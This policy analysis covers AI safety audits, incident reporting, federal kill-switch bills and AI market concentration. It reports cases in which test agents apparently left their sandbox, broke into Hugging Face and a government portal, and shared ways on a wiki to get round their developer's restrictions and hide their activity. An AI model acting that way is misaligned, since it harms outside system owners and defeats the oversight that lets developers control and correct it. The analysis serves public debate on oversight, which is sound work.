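The Illinois law is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. Its sponsor, State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). How much an audit can contribute to that depends on what the auditor sets out to establish, as OpenAI's intention to keep its test agents off the internet illustrates.

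An auditor would first check that the control exists by reading the rules for test environments, inspecting the network settings and interviewing the engineers responsible. At OpenAI in the spring, the auditor would presumably have found a sandbox with real restrictions. This step is the easiest, but it fails when the auditor does not know where to look. Anthropic's three incidents began in or around an environment run by an outside contractor, so an auditor who inspected only Anthropic's own systems could have concluded that the necessary controls were in place.

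The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, without redactions. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for secrets worth billions of dollars, but they make it harder for the auditor to compare an engineer's statement from March with a log from June.

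The auditor would then check that the control operates. It could start a program inside the sandbox and try to reach an outside website, then read records of past runs to see whether any agent had succeeded. Rare failures are easy to miss this way. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. If each incident was a single run, an auditor who read *n* runs at random would have found at least one of them with a probability of about

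1 − (1 − *n*/141,006)³

An auditor who read 1,000 runs would have had a 2% chance of finding a failure, and would have had to read about 89,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Searching for warning signs, such as traffic to unfamiliar addresses, is much more efficient, but it finds only the kinds of failure somebody has anticipated.

A control also includes the people who respond to it. OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert in June, but the staff let the test continue. An auditor who tested only the tool would have passed it. To find the weakness, the auditor would have needed to trigger an alert without warning the staff and watch what they did.

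The most important question, and the hardest to answer, is whether the control is sufficient. A sandbox that contains one model may not contain the next, especially if the next is better at finding security flaws. An annual audit could be eleven months old by the time a developer tests that model. The auditor could run its own attacks, though the model might recognise the test. The auditor also needs an agreed standard for "sufficient", and none exists. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the technology lobbyist Matt Schruers, speaking at a debate in Washington, said lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure. He suggested building on the work of existing standards bodies. Schruers represents companies that may have to pay for audits, but he is right that the definition must come first.

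Illinois avoids the question by having auditors measure each developer against the developer's own framework. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The audit provisions do not require the auditor to judge whether the framework itself is good enough. The audit duty also covers only the section of the law on frameworks and publications. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor need not check whether the company met the 72-hour deadline unless the framework includes a commitment on incident reporting.

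A developer can therefore pass more easily by promising less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. It also says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The state laws make it harder for a developer to weaken its commitments quietly, but they do not stop it from doing so openly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, and it can be fined for breaking a promise still in the framework.

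### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois law, the developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees. But an auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, and because only a handful of companies will need these audits, an auditor that loses one client could lose much of its business. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who plans to reintroduce an AI safety bill, said at the Washington debate that his colleagues were trying to solve this problem without expanding government.

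Job offers create another conflict of interest. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The version that passed forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while the audit is under way, so an auditor can apply days after signing the report. It also has a broader ban on relationships that could reasonably impair independence, which officials might use against the most obvious cases.

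A proposal in Lawfare would have a self-regulatory organisation, like the one that polices American stockbrokers, write and enforce common rules. Every frontier developer would have to obey them, and could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. According to the proposal, critics expect the industry to capture such a body, but careful design can prevent this. The organisation's rules would at least provide the missing standard, so auditors would no longer measure each company only against its own promises.

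Nat Purser works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), she argues that as models grow more powerful, it is getting harder to oversee them and to understand why they act as they do. This is a good reason to start training auditors now, but it also suggests that their conclusions about future models will be less certain than people familiar with financial audits would expect.

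### Employees who speak up

Employees can spot problems as they happen, between an auditor's annual visits. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and inform their directors and officers about reports every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to show it to that person.

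The rules of proof favour the employee. An employee who sues must show that reporting probably contributed to the retaliation. The company then has to prove, by the much stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety engineer qualifies, but a salesperson who comes across evidence of such a risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list reports to journalists or to the owner of a computer that an agent has broken into, so an OpenAI engineer who had emailed Services Australia in August could not have relied on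 it.

Illinois has whistleblower rules too, and Davis Wright Tremaine says they require more of companies' internal reporting systems. New York's amended Act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU applies its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act.

### Enforcement so far

Of the three state safety laws, only SB 53 was in force during the 2026 incidents. No lawsuit or fine under it appears to have become public by early December, which could mean that developers complied, that nothing met the law's definitions, or that investigations are still under way. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because incident reports, assessments of internal use and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The state's first summary of incidents, which will be anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027.

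The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It has OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but it does not appear to have announced a penalty against any frontier developer since. New York and Illinois cannot enforce anything until January. Mandatory federal incident reporting is still a proposal.

### Would these duties have revealed the Medicare breach sooner?

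OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. SB 53 was in force throughout, but it requires a report only for a "critical safety incident", which has four forms:

- tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
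- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Medicare breach fits none of them well. Nobody was hurt, and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York and Illinois use the same list, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped even if the laws had been in force.

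If legislators had made any unauthorised entry into somebody else's computer system reportable, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before it told Australia. But the report would have gone to a state office that must keep it out of public records. California's officials may forward such reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but foreign governments are not on that list, so the flaw in the portal could have stayed open just as long.

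The European code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so the deadline would have been 17 August. Reading a statistics portal's internal files probably doesn't count as serious, and any report would have gone to Brussels.

The wiki fits the existing laws better, because the agents there shared ways to get round OpenAI's restrictions and hide their activity. If that amounted to deceiving the developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and if OpenAI knew about it on 22 June, California's deadline for reporting it was 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. All three conditions are disputable, and OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether they were met. A report might have prompted officials to ask questions, but SB 53 did not require anyone to warn other companies.

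In the Medicare case, the missing duty is to tell the owner of the affected system. Under EU privacy law, an organisation that suffers a serious leak of personal data must notify the regulator within 72 hours where feasible, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. A similar rule for AI agents would have cut most of the 29 days that OpenAI waited after recording the breach, but would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. To find breaches sooner, a developer has to search its agents' runs routinely, and an auditor could check that it does. The state laws require a framework to explain how the developer identifies critical incidents, but they set no minimum for how often the developer must search for them.

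## The case for a government power to stop a system

California's SB 53 requires a state office to review reports of critical safety incidents but gives the office no power to stop the system that caused one. Some legislators want a public authority that can order a developer to slow, restrict or switch off a system. Two bills in the US House of Representatives, each with Republican and Democratic sponsors, would create such a power.

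### Why not leave it to the company?

The intrusion at Hugging Face took three days. A report filed under a 72-hour deadline could have arrived as the agents finished, and an annual audit would have come much later. Supporters of a government stop power conclude that someone outside the company must be able to act while a system is running. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

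They also doubt that a company with rivals will stop its own system. Suppose a developer earns $40 million a day from a model and finds that its agents have been leaving their sandbox. Halting the model for two weeks would cost $560 million, and customers who moved to a rival might not come back. Continuing would cost the company nothing unless something went wrong, and then people outside the company would bear much of the damage. Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run two of the leading developers, both made slowing down conditional on others doing the same.

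The events of 2026 are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, stopped its tests within an hour of an alert, while OpenAI let its tests continue after warnings in June and July. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July response did not understand what was happening, which explains their decision at least as well as rivalry does. An official with the power to order a halt would not have understood either unless someone had told them, so the power is little use without a duty to report.

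An order also leaves part of the rivalry problem unsolved, because both bills direct orders at a single developer, whose competitors could go on selling. The main difference from a voluntary stop is that the developer would have no choice, and its competitors would know that they could be ordered to stop too.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. The bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules for the largest operators. Those operators would have to keep the technical means to stop running a model, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut down the whole system.

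The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices. The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. That phrase could mean all of a company's large systems together or only the particular model. Under the narrower reading, the law would not at first cover the newest systems, because a model released in March 2027, for example, would have earned nothing in 2026. The Secretary must update both definitions within the same 90 days and could settle the question then.

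An operator must report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. If the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that such an incident has occurred, the department can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The operator must then preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has obeyed. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration does not suspend the order. Ordinary violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day.

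The argument for this power is that reports come too late, yet the Secretary could use it only after an incident, even if officials had convincing evidence that one was about to happen. The Secretary may require operators to be ready to respond to a "credible risk", but the bill does not let the department order that response before an incident.

### The FRONTIER Act

H.R. 9925 would give the Secretary of Commerce the power to stop a system and combine it with reporting and audit duties like those in the states. Its lead sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Crowell & Moring says the bill was introduced in June, but the Congressional Record (2026), the official journal of Congress, lists it among the bills introduced on 23 July. The mistaken date probably comes from the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that the two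 sponsors released on 4 June. They later split up the draft, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of duties:

- Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, on the same "reasonable belief" test as in New York and Illinois.
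- Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year.
- Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending across three years must also retain a verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. It would report at least every six months.

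The verification organisation would judge whether a framework is good enough, which auditors in Illinois are not required to do. The standard is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no method for weighing faster drug research against a small chance of a thousand deaths. Each organisation would propose its own method when applying for a licence.

An organisation that finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order could take effect before anyone had prepared a technical assessment, and would last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have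 to justify the order, but until a final order was issued, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defied an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This would be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit on officials guards against improvised or political shutdowns, but it could conflict with the Kill Switch Act. If Congress passed both bills as written, a developer could argue that a Homeland Security order was really about a future catastrophe and therefore void. The department would reply that it was responding to a past incident.

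### Would either bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Supporters of both bills cited OpenAI's breach. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But the breach is a difficult case for both bills because the attack began inside a test and an unreleased model carried out most of it.

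| Bill | Clause | What it requires | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch | Covered entity | Offers a large system to others; $500m in revenue from it | Yes, through OpenAI's public products |
| Kill Switch | Covered technology | Over $100m of computing | Probably; it depends on the research model's cost |
| Kill Switch | Setting of the incident | "Outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | Probably not |
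| Kill Switch | Sabotage | Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction | No public evidence |
| Kill Switch | Severe harm | 10 deaths or $100m in damage | No public evidence |
| Kill Switch | Concealment | Hiding actions from monitoring or shutdown mechanisms | Disputable |
| Kill Switch | Loss-of-control scenario | Pursuit of an unintended goal, again outside testing | Probably not |
| FRONTIER | Frontier developer | Trained or began training a model above 10²⁶ operations | Almost certainly |
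| FRONTIER | Model weights | Unauthorised access, change or removal | No public evidence |
| FRONTIER | Catastrophic harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | No |
| FRONTIER | Loss of control | No definition, no minimum harm, no exception for tests | Yes, on a broad reading |
| FRONTIER | Deception of the developer | Outside a test designed to provoke it; materially higher catastrophic risk | Disputable |
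| FRONTIER | Emergency order | Imminent risk of catastrophic harm | Probably not |

The testing exception is the main obstacle to applying the Kill Switch Act to the attack. The best argument against the exception is that the bill defines red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, as taking place "in a controlled environment", and the agents' environment was no longer controlled once they reached the internet. However, the exception also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and a benchmark such as ExploitGym seems to qualify. Homeland Security could still argue that breaking into another company is not part of any test, wherever the break-in starts.

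A loss-of-control scenario also requires a goal that the developer did not intend. OpenAI says its models pursued an intended goal, solving the test, by forbidden means. The bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without authorisation, which comes closer to covering this conduct, but a court might not let an example widen the main definition.

The bill might apply even though the model was unreleased. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes covered systems as those that companies offer to third parties, but the bill applies that condition to the company and defines a covered system only by its computing cost. Because OpenAI offers products to the public, its unreleased models could also be covered, though a court might read the two definitions together.

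The attack is very unlikely to have influenced this wording, because the sponsors' copy has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers loss of control even during a test and even if nobody is hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, though. The attack qualifies if the term means that a system exceeded its authority and nobody stopped it in time, but not under the much stricter definition by Bengio and colleagues.

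The deadline would have depended on what OpenAI's staff knew. If the evidence of 5 July supported a reasonable belief, the deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the main intrusion began. If OpenAI had no basis for that belief until the discovery of 20 July, the deadline would have been 23 July, two days after OpenAI told the public. The report would also have been confidential, so the incident could have stayed secret despite Houchin's hopes. State attorneys general could opt in to receive such reports. Congress would get a summary without names, and the first would not be due until January 2028.

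An emergency order could have covered both the test and the unreleased model, but the risk was probably too small. The bill lists autonomous cyberattacks as dangerous conduct, yet nothing known about the attack suggests damage close to $1 billion. A bold Secretary might have argued that agents inside a platform where thousands of developers get their software could cause far more damage. Without that argument, the Commerce Department would have known about the attack but lacked the power to stop it. Homeland Security would have faced a lower threshold of harm, but the exception for testing would probably have prevented it from acting.

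### Switching off a model that runs in many places

A model's weights are files, and a developer can run many copies of them in several data centres at once, so shutting the model down means stopping every copy and preventing anyone from starting another. A developer that has kept the weights to itself can do this. If it has published them, anybody with enough hardware may be running a copy, and an order to the developer will not stop those copies. The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consider how companies release weights when updating its definitions, but it provides no way to recall weights that have already been published.

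Under the FRONTIER Act, an order suspending a model would by default also apply to any modified version of that model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could not evade the order by retraining the model slightly and relaunching it under a new name. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly working with them, but not a stranger abroad who already had a copy.

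Stopping the model may not end the damage an agent has begun. The scaffolding starts no new actions without requests from the model, but programs the agent has already launched can keep running. Switching off every copy of the model at OpenAI would not have removed the agents' code from Hugging Face's servers or changed any password they had read. Somebody would have had to tell Hugging Face what to look for. The Kill Switch Act requires an operator under an order to notify the system's other operators and users, but not the people the system has harmed.

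A narrower order may work better than a full shutdown. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary must consider requiring operators to be able to slow a system, disable one of its capabilities or restore an earlier version. Cutting the agents' internet access in July would have stopped them from reaching Hugging Face and left OpenAI's public services running.

### What a halt would cost

A full shutdown would also affect customers who had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on frontier models. A manufacturer that used a model to pay invoices could go back to paying them by hand if it still employed people who knew how. A hospital that used the same model to schedule operations would have less time to adapt. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider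 the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a switch to a backup or an earlier version, though an earlier version would be safer only if it did not have the same fault.

False alarms would add to the harm that halts cause. Suppose one alert in 100 is a real emergency, and officials judge each alert correctly nine times in ten. Among 1,000 alerts, they would order a halt in 9 of the 10 real emergencies and in 99 of the 990 false alarms, so about 92% of the halts would be mistakes. This is a reason to set a high threshold, as the FRONTIER Act does, or to start with measures that do little harm if the alarm is false.

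Developers may compare the cost of obeying with the cost of refusing. A penalty of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company that earned more than that from a system would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay in penalties. The FRONTIER Act's penalty is $10 million a day, which puts the break-even point at $3.65 billion a year. That bill's prison sentences are harder to treat as a business expense, and under either bill the attorney general could ask a court to intervene.

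### A national ceiling or a national floor

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt much of the state legislation on frontier AI. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws.

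The sponsors want one national standard instead of separate state laws. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Houchin warned that fifty different state laws could leave the country behind China. Opponents answer that states have acted while Congress has not. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

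The June draft had already divided people who wanted federal rules. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, quoted in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it do more harm than good. The draft's preemption was broader than the FRONTIER Act's but would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it, whereas the FRONTIER Act's has no end date.

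The FRONTIER Act's preemption would also cause two practical problems. First, it appears to take effect as soon as the bill becomes law, while the federal duties would start later. The department would have up to 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have at least a year to publish frameworks. In the meantime, there might be no state or federal rules in force. Second, the ban on state reporting rules is very broad. A state could not pass an AI-specific law requiring developers to tell its health department that an agent had broken into the health department's computers, although a general data-breach law could still require it.

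On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal law a floor for state laws rather than a ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast, her outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one and preempt those that protect them less. California's 15-day deadline would presumably give way to the federal 72 hours, while a state could still require reports within 24 hours. A state law with a shorter deadline but a narrower list of incidents would be harder to compare with the federal one. Trahan has not yet published the text of a revised bill.

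### Prospects in the new Congress

Both bills were still in committee in the latest reports, and both will lapse on 3 January unless they pass first. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. Lieu wants his bill passed in the remaining weeks of this Congress.

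If that fails, he will be well placed to try again, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

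They could lose those Republicans' support over the disagreement about preemption. Lieu says he would reject a bill that bars states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would reportedly expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats could pass such a bill in the House on their own, but probably not in the Senate.

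Congress may find it easier to agree on liability. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that hack into computer systems. Trahan has a similar bill. Neither bill would need an official to decide when to switch a system off, but people could sue only after the damage was done.

States may act sooner. The November elections gave Democrats full control of six more state governments. If those states pass their own frontier AI laws in 2027, a federal ceiling would displace more state rules than it would today, and members of Congress from those states would have more reason to oppose it.

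## The case for reducing concentration

Critics of concentration think that many problems of supervision arise because so many customers depend on so few developers that officials hesitate to act and customers cannot leave. A government would find it easier to halt a model if the hospital using it could switch to another supplier the same afternoon. These critics think audits and stop orders leave this dependence in place, so they want more developers, or at least developers with less power over everyone else.

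The computer scientist Andy Konwinski makes this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he understands why people want to limit access to a few trusted companies. But those companies then decide who may work on the most capable models and what research they may do. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy that could make its product give worse answers, without telling users, to people who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected, but he is more troubled that the company assumed the decision was its to make. (Konwinski co-founded Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with the large developers, so he has a stake in the matter.)

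### How many developers the market can support

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, trace concentration largely to the cost of building a model. A developer pays a very large sum to train it, a smaller sum to adapt it to each kind of work, and comparatively little for each answer. The training cost per customer falls as the number of customers rises, which is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because a model trained once can earn money in many industries, for example by checking invoices, planning holidays and correcting computer code.

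These costs limit the number of developers. Let M be the yearly revenue from all customers minus the cost of running the models, and let F be what each firm must spend on training every year to stay at the frontier. If N firms share the market equally, each receives M/N, which covers its training costs only if M/N is at least F. The market can therefore support about M/F firms.

Suppose M starts at $60 billion and doubles every year, while F starts at $5 billion and triples.

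| Year | M ($ billion) | F ($ billion) | M/F | Firms that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 1 | 120 | 15 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 2 | 240 | 45 | 5.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 480 | 135 | 3.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 960 | 405 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,920 | 1,215 | 1.6 | 1 |

The market grows to 32 times its original size and still ends up with one firm. The tripling of F has some basis, since Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models had grown about threefold a year. The doubling of M is only an assumption. If M tripled and F doubled instead, there would be room for 18 firms after a year rather than 8. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster, but that no cost can outgrow the whole economy forever.

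The formula assumes that firms have equal shares, which is rare in real markets. If one firm took half the margin in year 2, the remaining $120 billion would support only two rivals, leaving three firms instead of five. Competition also lowers M by pushing down prices. In 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, prices barely covered the cost of running the models, so the formula would have predicted almost no survivors. Yet by then 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of every rival a year earlier. Investors were covering losses in the hope of owning an eventual winner. Social networks and online shops went through a similar period before most of the competitors disappeared.

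F could also fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a preprint on the prices of language models, reports a 63-fold gap in training costs between American and Chinese developers and attributes it to the design of the models. The true gap may be smaller, because published estimates usually count only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it. Cheaper methods also help new firms only if the leaders don't use them to train better models at the same cost as before.

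### Chips, staff and cloud money

A new developer needs chips, computing power and researchers as well as money. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most models, at 90% in 2023. Three companies had 74% of the market for cloud services, which rent out computing power. Researchers prefer to work where they can use these chips, and a newcomer often has to pay them a premium to leave a leading laboratory. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 73% in 2022, which leaves fewer of them in universities to teach the next group.

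They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer whose own staff use the best model for programming can build the next model sooner, so a small lead may grow. Because this advantage comes from internal deployment, customers can't reduce it by switching to a competitor.

The largest cloud companies have tied themselves to developers by investing in them. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, required companies to provide documents for a staff study of three such partnerships, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The study cites public reports that Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. All three investors also build their own models.

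The investors received equity and, in some cases, a share of revenue, exclusive rights or a say in the developer's decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services. If a cloud company invests $4 billion and the developer must spend $3 billion of it on that company's computers, most of the cash returns to the investor as sales that rival cloud companies can't compete for. The developer also writes its software for the investor's systems, which makes switching expensive. The investor may see the developer's technical methods, finances and customer figures, and could use them to build a competing product.

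The study lists these effects as things to watch. FTC staff did not assess whether any company had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). The partnerships may also have increased competition among frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received discounted computing power, and without it there might be fewer such developers.

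### Agents that are hard to leave

Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he argues that developers want to profit from agents because customers can easily replace one language model with another. An agent is harder to replace. After two years, the manufacturer's invoice agent would have a record of which supplier always rounds up and which sends every bill twice. If the manufacturer could not take that record to another provider, a better or cheaper agent would have to start without it.

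Large technology companies can also put their agents in products people already use. Google bundles Gemini with its search engine and Android phones, Meta bundles Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft bundles Copilot with Office. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, examined this advantage in *AI agents* in July 2026. It concludes that starting an agent company is easier than training a model, because the company can use somebody else's model. Growing the company is much harder, because it must pay to reach users its largest rivals already reach through their own products. It also depends on continued access to the model. According to *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, model developers could shut agent makers out by later making that access worse.

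Companies that run shops and banks have power over agents too. Mint's *Amazon doesn’t want Meta’s AI agent to shop on its site* reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop and sued Perplexity over a similar agent. Amazon says it cannot be sure that a bot is carrying out a real customer's wishes, which is a reasonable concern after this year's incidents. Amazon would also lose advertising income, because agents don't look at ads. The Journal's *Could an AI agent work for you* reports that Delta Air Lines and several large American banks also block outside agents, and that Meta has made deals that let its assistant shop at Walmart and other chains. A small agent company would struggle to negotiate hundreds of such deals.

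### What the market figures show

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Four equal firms give 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. *Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (2026) explains that dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce it.

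*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the index for language-model services at 4,558 in early 2023 and roughly 2,090 three years later, a fall of 54%. That is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and China's DeepSeek rose from nothing to 13% within 18 months. The preprint now classes the market as "moderately concentrated", but the index is still above 1,800, the threshold for high concentration in the 2023 American merger guidelines.

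The OECD's figures also show more competition. The number of developers of language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Eight of them offered the best quality available at some price, compared with two developers three years earlier, and most kept that position for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%. But agents use far more computing per task than chatbots, so a customer's total bill may still rise.

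The market for agents looks much more concentrated than the market for models, where customers can choose among dozens. The French authority reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold more than 84% of the agent market. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* traces that figure to worldwide data for May 2026 from the analytics company Sensor Tower.

None of these numbers proves that a company can exploit its customers. A firm may have a large share because its product is better, and economists cited in *Supply-Chain Chokepoints* warn against inferring market power from concentration alone. Critics have a stronger argument when they ask whether a new firm could still enter the market and grow. So far, a new firm can still do this in AI models, but only if it has billions of dollars.

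### Mergers, partnerships and the cloud

Competition authorities can stop a leading company from buying its rivals, but they normally act only on takeovers. In March 2024, without buying the start-up Inflection AI, Microsoft hired its co-founders and most of its staff and agreed to pay it $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals acquisitions by proxy. To catch them, an authority would have to review licences, mass hiring and investments as well as takeovers. It could then block a deal, or allow it without any board seat or exclusivity clause.

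Merger control and breakups cannot keep more developers in business than the market can support. If M/F is three, blocking a merger between the third and fourth developers will only postpone the failure of one of them, and splitting the largest developer in two would have the same problem. Merger control works best when M/F is higher than the number of firms and a company is buying competitors that could have survived.

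Separating cloud services from models would address the conflict of interest that the FTC staff described. A strict rule would bar cloud companies from owning or funding frontier developers. A milder rule, which Korinek and Vipra suggest, would require a company to keep certain data in separate silos, so that Microsoft's model builders could not use what its cloud business knew about OpenAI. The strict rule would remove the conflict entirely, but it would also remove a major source of the money that pays for F. If no other investor replaced that money, there would be fewer developers. The milder rule avoids this problem, though somebody would have to check that the data stayed separate.

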